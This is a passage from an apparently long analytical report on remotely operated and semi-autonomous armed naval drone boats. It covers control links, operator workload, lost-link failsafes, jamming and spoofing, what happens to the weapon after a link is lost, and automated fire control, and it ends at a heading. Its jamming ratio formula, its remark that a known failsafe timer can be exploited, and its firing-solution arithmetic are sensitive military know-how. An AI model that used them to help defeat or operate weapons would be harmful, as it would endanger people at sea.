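| K3 Scout | Control hub at Portsmouth; other sites in trials | Unclear | Mesh radio or satellite |

*Protector USV*, a slide deck from the boat's manufacturer, Rafael, lists five ways to steer the Protector from its console. The operator can steer by hand, set a course and speed, send the boat to one waypoint, or give it a route with several. The fifth, "LOS steering", probably means pointing the boat along the camera's line of sight. An operator might use three of these in one patrol, so the boat can switch between remote control and waypoint navigation several times.

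A crew can pass control of a Protector from one station to another. NDIA's *Unmanned Surface Combat System* (2008), slides from a US defence industry conference, lists hand-off between ship and shore as a feature. For example, a base could launch the boat and a frigate could take control further out.

ULAQ's builders put more emphasis on preventing unauthorized control. Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW* reported that the boat's encrypted link lets only its dedicated control station operate it. This is a sensible protection against hijacking, but it probably means a frigate needs its own ULAQ station aboard before it can take control of the boat. An operator at the station can steer the boat directly or monitor it while its software steers.

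Marlin's station does all of this from a portable container, according to Aselsan's data sheet *Unmanned Surface Vehicle MARLIN* (2023). Janes reported that Marlin's operators have also launched a missile by remote control from a station on land.

### The British squadron

The Royal Navy commissioned its 1st Autonomous Squadron at Portsmouth on 5 November 2026. About 180 people serve in it, as many as in a Type 23 frigate, according to *Royal Navy establishes first autonomous squadron as hybrid fleet takes shape* (Bahtic, 2026). They work in two watches so that the squadron can operate around the clock. At the ceremony, operators in a control hub manoeuvred the squadron's Krakens and Rattlers around Portsmouth Harbour, rather than leaving the boats to navigate themselves.

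The squadron's commanding officer, Commander Helen Coxon, said its job was now "to put these vessels to work", alone or in a task group with allies. The squadron will also bring new types of drone boat into the fleet. This changes the Royal Navy's March plan, which assigned the K3s to the Coastal Forces Squadron and 47 Commando Royal Marines (*Navy to buy 20 uncrewed boats as testbeds for future operations*, 2026). Putting operators in one unit should make it easier to train them to the same standard, though marines on a raid may still want their own boat.

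The 180 people work out at nine for each of the 20 K3s. Many of them presumably maintain the boats, launch them or plan missions, but there is no public breakdown. If each K3 needs two operators, a watch of 90 could run all 20 boats at once with 40 people at consoles, leaving 50 for everything else. Drone boats keep sailors out of danger, but these numbers don't clearly show that using them greatly reduces the number of sailors a navy needs.

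The two-person figure comes from the Rattler trials in 2025. The Royal Navy says one person pilots each boat while the other runs its onboard systems and helps manage the live data, both working from "plug and play" laptops. In the demonstration off Scotland, sailors, marines and soldiers piloted the boats from the experimental ship XV Patrick Blackett in Portsmouth. Over 72 hours of training, the Rattlers escorted HMS Tyne and HMS Stirling Castle, which played foreign warships. A crewed patrol boat and a Merlin helicopter also took part, so people were nearby if something went wrong.

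That trial is good evidence that operators can steer small boats from 500 miles away in an exercise, but weaker evidence that they could do so in a war, because the published account mentions no jamming and British ships played the foreign warships.

Two weeks before that announcement, the Royal Navy (2025) described a similar trial, in which a pilot at Chivenor in North Devon controlled a K3 off Portsmouth, more than 150 miles away. This appears to be the exercise for which Kraken had no certificate, in which case the long distance was partly a way to get around that problem. The arrangement still worked, and the team connected the boat to a complex military network within two days.

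Training the operators has taken more effort than the Navy expected. Captain Adam Ballard told UK Defence Journal that the Navy had been through three versions of the operator course, which the Maritime and Coastguard Agency endorsed. The Navy also had to rethink the control screens once real operators used them, and it has ordered a virtual training system in which crews can rehearse missions.

### How far a radio reaches

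The simplest link is a radio on the boat and another at the control station. Most radios that can carry live video need a clear path between the antennas, so the curve of the Earth limits their range. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, which puts the radio horizon a little beyond the visible one:

distance in km = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. For a boat with its antenna at 3 m and a shore mast of 25 m, the distance is 4.12 × (1.73 + 5), or about 28 km. Past that point, a more powerful transmitter does little good because the sea is in the way. Raising either antenna helps much more:

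| Other antenna | Height | Radio horizon from a boat with a 3 m antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Small ship's mast | 10 m | 20 km |
| Shore mast | 25 m | 28 km |
| Small drone | 150 m | 58 km |
| Aircraft | 3,000 m | 233 km |

Older figures for the Protector fit this well. StrategyPage's *Warships With No One On Board* (2009) gave its control range as the horizon, or at least 10 to 20 km, and the 2008 conference slides show 20 km on a diagram of the link.

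Naval Technology gives ULAQ's line-of-sight link a range of more than 200 km, which is harder to reconcile with the geometry. If the boat's antenna is 3 m above the water, the other antenna would have to be about 2,200 m up to reach that far. A mountaintop or an aircraft could provide that height, but a truck on a beach could not. The 200 km is most likely the radio's range when nothing blocks the signal, and the range from an ordinary coastal station should be a small fraction of it.

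A relay aircraft extends a radio link beyond the horizon by receiving the signal from one side and sending it on to the other. A small aerial drone at 150 m, placed between the boat and the 25 m shore mast, could in theory stretch the link from 28 km to nearly 130 km. However, the navy must then launch, refuel and protect a second uncrewed vehicle, and the boat loses its link if the drone goes down.

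A mesh network reduces that dependence on one relay. Each ship, boat or aircraft can pass on data for the others, so a message can take another route if one of them drops out. In a two-week exercise at Portsmouth in 2026, the Royal Navy used a mesh to connect K3s and other vehicles to a command post ashore (Royal Navy, 2026). Forces News reported that the network also included Puma drones and Wildcat helicopters, and described the connections as "low-bandwidth".

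On a weak network, an operator could keep directing a boat between waypoints long after the video had become too poor to identify a target. A new waypoint or a position report takes only a few dozen bytes, while live video takes roughly a million bits per second.

### Satellites and delay

Satellites remove the horizon problem almost entirely. Turkey first controlled Marlin by satellite during an exercise in 2024, its defence ministry told Janes. TAIS Shipyards' *USV Unmanned Surface Vehicle (MARLIN)* lists broadband and narrowband satellite systems for the boat, plus ordinary radio and 4G. The 4G link is useful only near a coast with phone masts.

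In the longest-distance example, Defence Blog's *Elbit Systems’ USV system performed live remotely operated anti-submarine warfare mission* reported that two operators at an arms fair ran Israel's Seagull boat in Haifa Bay, 3,515 km away, and used its sonar to detect and classify objects. This was a sales demonstration in home waters, but the operators controlled the payload as well as the steering.

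Ballard is less impressed by commercial satellite links: "Everyone thinks these systems are perfect the whole time. They're not." A small boat is a bad place for a satellite antenna, which has to stay pointed at the sky while the boat pitches, rolls and throws up spray. The Navy is spending a lot of time on fallback communications, and what a boat does when those fail too is a separate design problem.

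Even a perfect satellite link has a delay. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 km up. The video signal travels up to the satellite and down to the operator, and the operator's command returns the same way. The full trip is about 144,000 km, which takes 0.48 seconds at the speed of light. Video compression and signal processing can bring the total to 0.6 seconds or more.

At 40 knots a boat covers 20.6 metres per second, so it moves about 12 m, or one and a half times the length of a K3, during the roughly 0.6-second delay of a geostationary satellite link. Satellites in low orbit are much closer and can cut the delay to under a tenth of a second, or about 2 m of travel, if the rest of the network is fast.

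Twelve metres hardly matters in open water, but in a harbour it can be the width of the gap the boat has to pass through. Delay also makes people steer badly. The pilot turns the wheel, sees no response and turns it further, and then both commands take effect together. The usual solution is to have the boat make the fast corrections itself. If the pilot orders a course of 090 degrees and an onboard autopilot holds it, the delay affects when the turn starts but not how steadily the boat runs afterwards.

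Link delay could make it difficult to recover a boat at sea. Forces News' *Royal Navy puts Kraken drone boat through first warship launch and recovery* describes a ship towing an inflatable cradle while the K3 manoeuvres back into it. A pilot using a geostationary link would see the moving cradle a third of a second late, so it would make sense to first hand control to someone on the ship, who could use a direct radio link with almost no delay.

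Aiming has a similar problem. A speedboat crossing at 30 knots moves about 9 m in 0.6 seconds, more than the length of many speedboats, so an operator keeping a crosshair on it by hand would tend to aim behind it. The Protector's camera has automatic target tracking, and a tracker aboard the drone boat can follow the target without the satellite delay.

Automatic tracking doesn't make an order to cease fire arrive any sooner. If a fishing boat drifts into the line of fire, the operator sees it late and the order arrives later still. A machine gun firing 500 rounds a minute would fire five more rounds during a 0.6-second delay, on top of those it fired while the operator reacted.

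### What operators cannot see or feel

Unlike a sailor on deck, a remote operator sees only what the cameras show. A camera zoomed in to a 2-degree view covers a strip only 70 m wide at a range of 2 km. That helps the operator read a name on a hull but makes it easy to miss a second boat approaching from the side. Searching the whole horizon at that zoom would take 180 separate views, or 15 minutes at five seconds each. Rafael had added a 360-degree viewer to the Protector by 2008, presumably for this reason. Operators need both wide and zoomed views, because a wide view shows the surroundings but makes distant boats smaller on the screen.

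Identification may also require a conversation, which might establish, for example, that a man seen on camera holding something long and thin is fishing. StrategyPage describes a US Navy trial of a radio-controlled boat called Spartan Scout in the Persian Gulf in 2003, in which an Arabic linguist on the mother ship used the boat's loudspeaker and microphones to question the crews of suspicious vessels.

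Remote operators also cannot feel the boat's motion. Gilat points out that an officer aboard who drives too fast into high waves gets thrown around the bridge and slows down. A remote operator can drive just as fast and "continue sitting comfortably in his chair" while the boat takes the damage. Designers can add alarms to warn the operator, but Gilat cautions that too many would interfere with the mission. With experience, operators learn to act directly on numerical readings, much as pilots learn to fly on instruments.

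Ballard, drawing on 20 years on ships' bridges, makes a similar point, saying that watching a visualisation of the sea is "really different". This is one reason to be careful about assuming that a navy can staff drone boats with anyone who is good at video games, since someone who has no experience at sea may not know what a 2 m wave does to an 8 m boat.

### One operator and several boats

A navy that wants hundreds of drone boats cannot easily find two operators for each. It would need fewer operators if one person supervised several boats, but there is little public evidence that navies can do this with armed boats.

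At two people per boat, the five Rattlers that "swarmed" HMS Tyne would have needed ten people at the controls at any one time. The Royal Navy says that Rattlers can work together as a "wolf pack" and will in time operate without direct human control, and the K3's onboard AI is meant to lighten the operators' load, but these are mostly plans.

Elbit Systems offers a Seagull control system that can run two boats at once. Several people may operate that system, so one operator doesn't necessarily control both boats.

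Turkey has the most ambitious plan, for swarms of four explosive boats that share data and divide tasks among themselves. Operators would otherwise have to do both jobs. The boats would also have to keep formation and avoid collisions automatically, since one person cannot steer four fast boats at once. It is unclear how many people will supervise each swarm, or how much of this Turkey has demonstrated at sea with one person in charge.

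Researchers who study people working with robots have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out:

fan-out = (time a boat can run unattended + time it then needs from the operator) / time it needs from the operator

If each boat can patrol alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one operator can handle (9 + 3) / 3, or four boats. In a busy shipping lane, each boat might run alone for only two minutes before it needs another three minutes of attention. The number then drops to about 1.7, so the operator cannot keep up with two boats.

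The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the boats need the operator's attention at different times. Boats in a group tend to meet the same ferry, fog bank or enemy at about the same time. The operator also needs time to understand the situation after each switch between boats. The deck officers in the Norwegian study wanted to radio other ships before accepting a plan, which would have been much harder with four boats in four different conversations.

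Operators can also lose attention during quiet periods. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. A supervisor watching four boats on an uneventful night has a similar job, and better automation makes it duller. Shift length therefore matters for the new British squadron, but it is unclear whether its two watches mean 12-hour days or crews that alternate every few weeks.

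The queue is more serious when the boats are armed. Suppose four boats each find a possible target at the same moment, and the operator needs 30 seconds to judge each one. The fourth target waits 90 seconds, in which time a speedboat doing 30 knots covers 1.4 km. With a human in the loop, the fourth boat can't fire during that wait. This protects the target if it is a fishing boat, but if it is an attacker, the delay could be fatal for the ship the drone boat is guarding. The navy can add operators, accept the wait, or let the boats fire unless someone stops them. The last option is the cheapest, but it gives the operator the least time to notice a mistake.

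## What the boats do when the link is lost

When a drone boat loses its data connection at speed, its operators can no longer steer or stop it, so engineers have to program its response in advance. They also have to program a separate response for the weapon, because the safest action for the boat is not always the safest for its gun or missile.

The European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022) gives the most detailed public guidance on what a boat should do when it loses its link. The guide is advisory, and the nine EU countries that worked on it don't include Israel, Turkey or Britain, but the engineering problem is the same for all of them.

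### From a missed signal to a failsafe

A typical lost-link sequence has five steps:

1. The control station sends the boat a short "still connected" message at regular intervals, perhaps once a second. The boat's computer notices when several in a row fail to arrive.
2. The computer starts a timer. Waves and spray often block a small antenna for a few seconds, so it would be impractical to react to every gap.
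3. While the timer runs, the computer tries any other link the boat has, such as a satellite connection if the radio has failed.
4. If the timer runs out, the boat carries out its failsafe.
5. When the link returns, an operator checks the boat's condition and takes back control. The software should discard any orders that got stuck in the network, since an order to turn left may be dangerous ten minutes late.

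The European Defence Agency treats a lost link as critical only after a set time, which operators can adjust to suit the mission. The agency also stresses that the boat must detect the loss itself. An operator will probably notice quickly that the boat isn't responding, but can do almost nothing about it.

A link can also fail in only one direction. If an enemy jams the boat's receiver, the boat can't receive commands, but its transmissions may still reach the control station. The operator could then watch live video from the boat but be unable to control it.

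At 30 knots, a boat with a 60-second timer travels 926 m (half a nautical mile) before the failsafe begins. A 5-second timer cuts that to 77 m, but the boat might then stop needlessly dozens of times a day. As a compromise, the boat could slow to 10 knots after 5 seconds and hold that speed for the rest of the minute, covering about 360 m in total.

### The Starlink outages

The second link is only useful if it doesn't fail along with the first. In August 2025 a worldwide failure of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, disrupted a US Navy test off California and left about two dozen drone boats bobbing in the water for almost an hour. Jeans (2026) reported this for Reuters in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*, citing internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter.

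It is unclear whether the boats had a failsafe to stop them. In a one-knot current, each would have drifted most of a nautical mile in that time. That is probably harmless on a test range but could be serious in the Strait of Hormuz.

The Navy had found a different weakness in April 2025, during tests with boats and aerial drones. Starlink struggled to carry the data needed to control several vehicles at once. The Navy's safety report also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. Another series of tests had intermittent connection losses in the weeks before the August outage, and their cause was not immediately clear.

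An overloaded link is the easier problem to fix. The IMO code for civilian autonomous ships recommends ranking data in advance so that the most important data gets through when capacity falls. Orders to stop could then still arrive after the video had failed.

Ranking data does not help in a complete outage, when the boat needs a separate link. The European Defence Agency prefers physically different links, such as a satellite connection and a direct radio, because one fault is less likely to disable both. In the August 2025 outage, a second satellite terminal on the same network would not have helped.

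Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage because it works almost everywhere. His argument seems right for a boat used only for surveillance, but it is less convincing for an armed boat guarding a ship, unless the boat has another link or the ship has other protection.

### Choosing a failsafe

No failsafe is best everywhere. The ratings below are rough judgments, and they assume that the boat's engine and steering still work.

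| Failsafe | Danger to shipping | Danger to secrecy | Effect on the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | High in a busy channel, low in open water | High, since others can tow the boat away | Stops until the link returns |
| Hold position | Lower, but the boat is still an obstacle | High | Pauses, and the boat burns fuel |
| Return by a stored route | Depends on its collision avoidance | Lower, though an enemy could follow it home | Ends, but the navy keeps the boat |
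| Continue the mission | Depends on its collision avoidance, often for longer | Depends on where the mission takes it | Continues |
| Shut down and erase data | Same as drifting | Lower, but the hardware survives | Ends |
| Scuttle (sink the boat) | Low afterwards, apart from fuel and wreckage | Lowest in deep water | Ends, and the navy loses the boat |

Stopping is the simplest choice and needs no working sensors. The European Defence Agency suggests that the boat automatically stop, drop anchor and switch off suitable equipment. An anchor only helps in fairly shallow water, though, and other ships may not realise that the boat can't manoeuvre. The COLREGs generally don't require vessels under 12 m to show the lights that signal this, and most of the boats covered here are shorter than that.

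Someone then has to collect the boat. CHIRP, a British programme for confidential incident reports, warns that state-funded rescue services have no duty to recover uncrewed vessels, and that a damaged one can be dangerous to approach because it may move unpredictably or have live electrical systems. A loaded machine gun would make the approach much more dangerous. Britain has a naval salvage team for such jobs, but in 2024 the Defence Maritime Regulator was still awaiting legal advice on whether, for salvage purposes, an unresponsive drone boat counts as a vessel or as equipment.

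An enemy may also reach a drifting boat first. In August 2022 an Iranian naval ship towed a US Navy sailing drone in the Persian Gulf and released it after a US patrol ship and helicopter arrived. That drone was unarmed and had not lost its link, but a drifting boat would be at least as easy to take.

Returning by a stored route works well against local jamming, because the boat may regain its link as it leaves the area. But until a link returns, the boat has to cross any traffic unsupervised, and nobody can answer a radio call for it. An enemy who learns the route could also wait along it.

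Continuing the mission without a link is a smaller change for a boat that already steers itself. The European Defence Agency rates a lost link as a low risk in theory for such boats, but cautions that something unexpected may well happen that requires a person. According to Ynet's *Israel turns to naval drones as Iran war exposes maritime vulnerabilities* (2026), Elbit's Seagull can patrol for up to four days, which would leave plenty of time for such an event to occur.

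Scuttling is hard to justify when most link failures are temporary. Britain's K3s cost roughly £600,000 each, if the whole £12.3 million programme budget was spent on the 20 boats. If the US Navy's boats had been set to scuttle after half an hour without a link, the Starlink outage would have sunk about two dozen of them. Erasing the boat's data is a cheaper way to protect secrets, although the enemy could still study the hull, sensors and weapon.

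Navies can combine these options. A boat might hold position for ten minutes in case the link returns and then go home. Its operators could also vary the failsafe by location, so that the boat stops in a harbour, returns home from the open sea, and erases its data near an enemy coast. The European Defence Agency recommends that operators be able to reprogram these responses for each mission, and the IMO code allows for several fallback states.

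### What is public about particular boats

Public information about specific boats is much thinner:

| Boats or rules | Links the boat could switch between | Failsafe | Weapon after a lost link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector and Sea Knight (Israel) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Seagull (Israel) | Radio and satellite | Unclear | Unclear |
| ULAQ (Turkey) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Marlin (Turkey) | Radio, 4G and satellite | Unclear | Unclear |
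| Tufan and Yaktu (Turkey) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| K3 Scout (Britain) | Mesh radio and satellite | Unclear | No weapon known |
| Rattler (Britain) | Unclear | Unclear | No weapon known |
| British civilian workboat code | Depends on the boat | Operator must plan a safe state | Unclear |
| British naval regulator's guide | Depends on the boat | No single failsafe set | Weapons count towards the boat's risk category |

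A boat marked "Unclear" may still have a failsafe. Makers may describe it only in manuals for customers, and navies have a good reason to keep it secret. If an enemy knew that a boat stops after 60 seconds of jamming, they could stop it by jamming its link for that long.

The British civilian rules give the most detail. Operators must assess what happens if a boat loses its connection and how it can reach a safe state, according to Riviera's *Updated Workboat Code provides guidance on remotely operated vessels*. Its examples include using the engines to hold position, reducing speed, and warning other vessels with sound and lights. Maritime UK, an industry body, lists "Loss of Control Signal" among the emergencies operators should plan for.

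The Defence Maritime Regulator expects more evidence of safety for naval boats that operate further away or with little or no communication. Its guide leaves the detailed certification requirements to a separate chapter of the Naval Authority's rules. This approach lets the regulator treat a harbour trainer and a long-range patrol boat differently, but the public can't learn from it what either boat would do if it lost its link.

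### Jamming and false positions

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a receiver is listening to. If the jammer and the control station use similar antennas and both have a clear path to the boat, a simple formula compares their signals:

jammer's signal / operator's signal = (jammer's power / operator's power) × (operator's distance / jammer's distance)²

If an operator 20 km from the boat and a jammer 2 km from it both transmit at 10 watts, the jammer's signal at the boat is (20 / 2)², or 100, times as strong as the operator's. This is a problem for armed boats because navies send them close to an enemy while the operators stay far away. Radios that hop rapidly between frequencies, or antennas that favour signals from one direction, make jamming harder but not impossible.

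Satellite navigation is easier to jam than most control links. Its signals come from about 20,000 km up and arrive extremely weak, so even a small jammer can drown them out nearby. Ynet, citing Bloomberg, reports that communicating and navigating despite electronic warfare and GPS jamming are among the main technical challenges for Israel's drone boats.

Spoofing, which feeds the receiver false signals, can be more dangerous than jamming because the receiver may keep reporting a position without any warning. If an enemy makes the boat calculate that it is 500 m east of its true position, the autopilot will compensate by steering 500 m too far west. Software can spot a sudden jump in position fairly easily, but a drift of half a metre per second is much harder to notice and would put the reported position off by 1.8 km after an hour.

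A boat has several ways to navigate without satellites:

- Inertial sensors keep working under jamming, but a constant error of 0.001 m/s² in measured acceleration puts the position wrong by 1.8 m after one minute and 180 m after ten.
- A compass and a speed sensor give a rough position for longer. If the compass is wrong by 1 degree, the boat will be about 650 m off course after 20 nautical miles. An unmeasured one-knot current adds a nautical mile of error every hour.
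- Radar or cameras can match the coastline to a chart. This stops errors from building up, but it needs a recognisable coast.

These methods are probably good enough to get a boat out of a jammed area, but not always to bring it through a narrow harbour entrance. That affects the choice of failsafe, since an enemy who jams the control link may well jam satellite navigation too. A boat that has lost its link but can still determine its position can follow its stored route home. If it has lost both link and position, it may do better to steer a compass course towards open water and try the link again from there.

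### What happens to the weapon

Civilian safety rules offer little guidance on the weapon. Lloyd's Register's *Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017) excludes risks from mission-specific equipment, which on an armed boat would presumably include the gun. Australia's naval rules for explosives on large uncrewed vessels (Australian Naval Classification Authority, 2024) deal mainly with safe storage and handling, and leave combat systems to another chapter. They require vessels with some autonomy to be able to warn an operator about hazards such as an overheating ammunition store, but the warning needs a working link to reach the operator.

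A navy has to decide four things in advance. The first is whether the gun goes safe, meaning that its electronics block firing until a person enables it again. With a human in the loop, a lost link already prevents new shots because no approval can arrive. With a human on the loop, the weapon can still fire after the link is lost, but the person can no longer stop it. It goes safe only if its designers have made it do so.

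The gun also needs a much shorter timer than the boat. If the link fails while an operator is firing, the order to cease fire may never arrive. With enough ammunition, a gun that fires 500 rounds a minute could fire 500 more before a 60-second timer ran out, but only about eight before a one-second timer did. A better design would let the gun fire only while it receives a continuous "keep firing" signal.

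If the camera is already tracking a target when the link is lost, it is useful to keep tracking it so that the operator can find the target again quickly when the link returns. But the tracker may have switched to another boat in the meantime, so the operator should identify the target again before firing.

Third, an approval given before the link fails may or may not lapse. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a speedboat and the link fails before the gun has a clear shot. At 30 knots, the speedboat moves about 600 m in the next forty seconds and may end up next to a ferry. The operator approved the shot in different circumstances, so the cautious choice is to cancel the approval when the link fails.

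The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive was less strict. It barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications, but the ban did not cover targets selected beforehand. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has since replaced that edition.

The fourth question concerns a missile already in flight. A missile that travels 5 km at 250 m/s is in the air for 20 seconds, which is ample time for a link to fail. What happens next depends on how it finds its target:

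- If the missile has its own seeker and has locked on, it can continue without the boat or the operator.
- If it follows a laser spot, the boat has to keep the laser on the target. A failsafe that switched everything off would leave the missile unguided, and it might land near someone else.
- If an operator steers it through the boat, it needs a programmed response, such as continuing to the last target or diving into the sea.

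A boat that goes safe should therefore block the next shot, but it need not switch off the equipment guiding a munition already fired. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small US flying munition that circles before it attacks, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. An explosive boat that loses its link near its target raises the same issue, except that the boat itself is the weapon.

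### If the controlling ship sinks

In October 2026 the US Navy sent a drone boat to sea with a carrier strike group for the first time. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, said, "Imagine having more guns out there," but the Navy has not disclosed which boat it sent or what it carries. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised the problem of what happens to such boats if the enemy sinks the ship controlling them.

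In a normal handover, the old station releases the boat and the new one accepts it. A sunken ship can't release its boat. The boat also has no way to distinguish a sinking from a power failure or jamming, since all three cut off the signal.

The usual safety rule makes it harder for another station to recover the boat. Both the European Defence Agency and the IMO want only one station to control a vessel at a time, because conflicting orders from two crews could cause a collision. A strict version of that rule would lock out the second station. ULAQ may be especially vulnerable because it reportedly accepts commands only from its dedicated station, and its navy would need a spare station with the right encryption keys.

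One solution is to store an order of succession in the boat. For example, it could accept orders from a named frigate after five minutes without contact, and from a base ashore after fifteen. The boat would have to signal to every station which one was in control, in case the first ship had only been jammed and regained contact. Under a similar provision in the IMO code for civilian ships, control should be transferable during a failure at the remote centre, and the current control location should be clearly shown at the centre and aboard the vessel.

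Taking over a boat's weapon should require more checks than taking over its steering. A new crew can safely tell a boat to slow down within seconds of connecting, but they don't yet know which nearby vessels the first crew had identified, which targets it had approved, or whether friendly survivors are in the water. It would make sense to keep the weapon from firing until an officer with authority over it has checked all this, even though the remaining ships most need protection in the minutes after an enemy sinks one.

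### Working without a link

A navy that wants an armed boat to keep working through jamming has to decide what happens to the boat's weapon. If the gun switches to safe, the boat can still scout, record its surroundings or act as a decoy. But it can't defend anything by force, so attackers could disarm a whole group of guard boats with a jammer.

The alternative is to let the boat fire on its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the expected military use of lethal autonomous weapons is to operate where communications are poor or absent. But the jamming that makes such a weapon attractive also cuts off the supervisor, who might have recognised that a target was a fishing boat.

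Approving targets before the link fails could work against a warship that people have already identified and that has no civilians nearby. It would not work for a boat guarding a port, because people cannot approve an attack on a speedboat they have not yet seen.

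## How guns and missiles are aimed and fired

An attack by an armed drone boat has nine steps. One is the operator's approval, and software can help with the other eight. Suppose a drone boat is guarding an anchored tanker when a speedboat comes out of a nearby harbour. The table shows how a modern remote weapon station and its operator might divide the steps.

| Step | What the equipment can do | What the operator does |
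|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick up the speedboat on radar or camera | Chooses where to search and checks doubtful echoes |
| Classify | Label it as a motor boat | Corrects wrong labels |
| Identify as hostile | Flag suspicious behaviour, such as a fast approach | Decides from its behaviour, radio replies and intelligence |
| Track | Keep the camera pointed at it | Selects it and checks that the tracker has not switched boats |
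| Aim | Calculate where to point the gun and turn it there | Picks the target, or steers the crosshair by hand |
| Approve | Block the trigger until approval arrives | Decides whether to attack |
| Fire | Release a burst when the aim is good | Holds down a trigger, or leaves the timing to software |
| Assess | Show live and recorded video | Judges whether the speedboat is still a threat |
| Cease | Stop after a set number of rounds, or before the gun swings towards the tanker | Releases the trigger or orders a stop |

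Identifying the speedboat as hostile is the hardest step to automate, and is easy to confuse with classifying it by type. BAE Systems' *Nautomate*, a 2026 brochure for the company's boat-control software, describes a camera system that sorts nearby traffic and navigation marks into 14 main categories, including sailing boats, passenger ships, motor boats and naval vessels. A speedboat full of explosives and one taking a family to the beach are both motor boats, so even perfect classification would not reveal what the people aboard intend.

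In 2019, US Navy engineers put a .50-calibre machine gun and a Hellfire missile launcher on a 40-foot (12 m) drone boat for an exercise with the Marines. According to NAVSEA's *Navy, Marine Corps Leaders Witness New Expeditionary Warfare USV in Action* (2019), the boat used radar and video to find and track other vessels. The weapons' own video and infrared systems then identified targets automatically, alerted the operator and provided fire control. The operator decided whether and when to engage. "We're not trying to develop weapons where the machine is in control," said Bob Gripshover, the project's technical manager.

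Software picked out the boats for the operator to consider, and the operator then made the decision. This filtering is useful when twenty boats are in view, but the operator starts with a reason to suspect whichever boat set off the alert and may never look closely at the others.

### Stabilisation, tracking and the firing solution

A remote weapon station has to cancel the boat's motion before it can aim. Gyroscopes measure how fast the mount is rotating, and motors turn the gun the other way. One degree of uncorrected roll would move the point of aim by about 17 m at a range of 1 km.

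The motors also have to be fast. A boat that rolls 10 degrees to each side in a 3-second cycle rotates at up to 21 degrees per second. At that speed, a correction that arrives a hundredth of a second late leaves the gun pointing 3.7 m off target at 1 km. The Mini-Typhoon, the gun mount on Israel's Protector, has a rated accuracy of 0.5 milliradians, which is half a metre at that range. Bullets spread by more than half a metre even from a perfectly steady gun.

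For video tracking, the operator marks the speedboat on the screen. Software finds the same pattern of pixels in each new frame and turns the mount to keep it centred. Because the software matches the boat's appearance, it can lose the boat in spray or switch to a similar boat passing in front without raising an alarm. According to Defence Industry Europe's *EOS Defense Systems USA demonstrates R400 weapon system on unmanned vessel*, the company has demonstrated its R400 weapon station on a drone boat over a satellite link, where the delay makes onboard tracking especially useful.

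The firing solution is the calculation of where to point the gun so that the bullet and the target arrive at the same place:

aim point = target's position + (target's velocity × bullet's flight time)

The flight time depends on the distance to the aim point, which the computer hasn't calculated yet. It therefore starts with the flight time to the target's present position, works out an aim point, recalculates the flight time to that point, and repeats until the aim point barely changes. It then adjusts for gravity, wind and the drone boat's own movement.

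Most of the measurements come from sensors on the mount. The Seahawk weapon station on BAE's P950 test boat has a thermal camera, a low-light television camera and a laser rangefinder beside its .50-calibre gun, according to Janes' *P950 unmanned testbed set for weapon firings*. The rangefinder measures the distance to the target, and the computer can estimate the target's velocity from changes in its range and bearing.

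These rough figures for a .50-calibre gun show why range matters so much. The target is crossing at 30 knots.

| | At 500 m | At 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet's flight time | 0.65 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Distance the target moves during the flight | 10 m | 25 m |
| Bullet's drop | 2 m | 12 m |
| Miss caused by a 1-milliradian aiming error | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| Miss caused by a 2-knot error in the target's speed | 0.7 m | 1.6 m |

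A gunner who aims by hand has to estimate the 25 m lead while the target bounces about on a screen. A computer can calculate the lead well if the target holds a steady course for the second or two that the bullet is in the air, but a weaving speedboat can spoil the calculation.

### BAE's November 2026 trial

BAE Systems has tested a drone boat whose software aims and fires once a person has approved the target. According to *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026), the company installed the Nautomate system on a P38, an ordinary crewed interceptor from the Omani builder Der'a that is 14 m long and can reach 60 knots. BAE wanted to show that it could convert another company's boat, and it prepared the system for the demonstration within a few days.

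In the first part of the trial, the boat autonomously patrolled an area, picked out a vessel playing the threat and chased it. The second part used a Seahawk weapon station from the British company MSI-Defence Systems. It had a human in the loop, because an operator identified the target as a threat and authorised the engagement. The software then automatically aimed the gun and fired from about 1 km away. The approval allowed it to fire only at the designated target.

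BAE reported direct hits at 1 km. A highly trained former Royal Marine operating the same type of weapon station manually had to close to about 500 m for comparable results. The company also said the software used less ammunition and kept up its performance at speed in challenging seas.

All these figures come from BAE, which sells the system. Bahtic says live firing succeeded on two consecutive days but does not give the trial's date or place, or the number of runs, rounds or hits. It is also unclear whether the target was moving. The manual result seems to come from one gunner, and another might have done better or worse.

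The Royal Navy has published more about a less ambitious comparison, between a new machine-gun mounting and the old one. The crew of the frigate HMS Argyll fired 3,500 rounds from the new mounting and 1,450 from the old one in more than three dozen shoots against still and moving targets, according to Forces News' *HMS Argyll tests new gunnery aid*. BAE's result would be much easier to judge if the company published similar numbers.

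The result is still believable. The same angular error causes twice as large a miss at twice the range, so hitting equally well from twice as far away requires about half the aiming error, or somewhat less once the longer flight time is included. Calculating the lead instead of guessing it could reasonably achieve that. *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* (Barth, 2026) describes US Army software for a similar job on land, which automates fire control on a remote weapon station so that a moving vehicle can shoot down aerial drones.

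An extra 500 m would help the drone boat stay out of range of some small arms. At a closing speed of 60 knots, the target would also take 16 seconds longer to reach the boat. But the operator would have to identify the target from twice as far away, and Nautomate's better aim doesn't make that easier.

### The earlier gun firings

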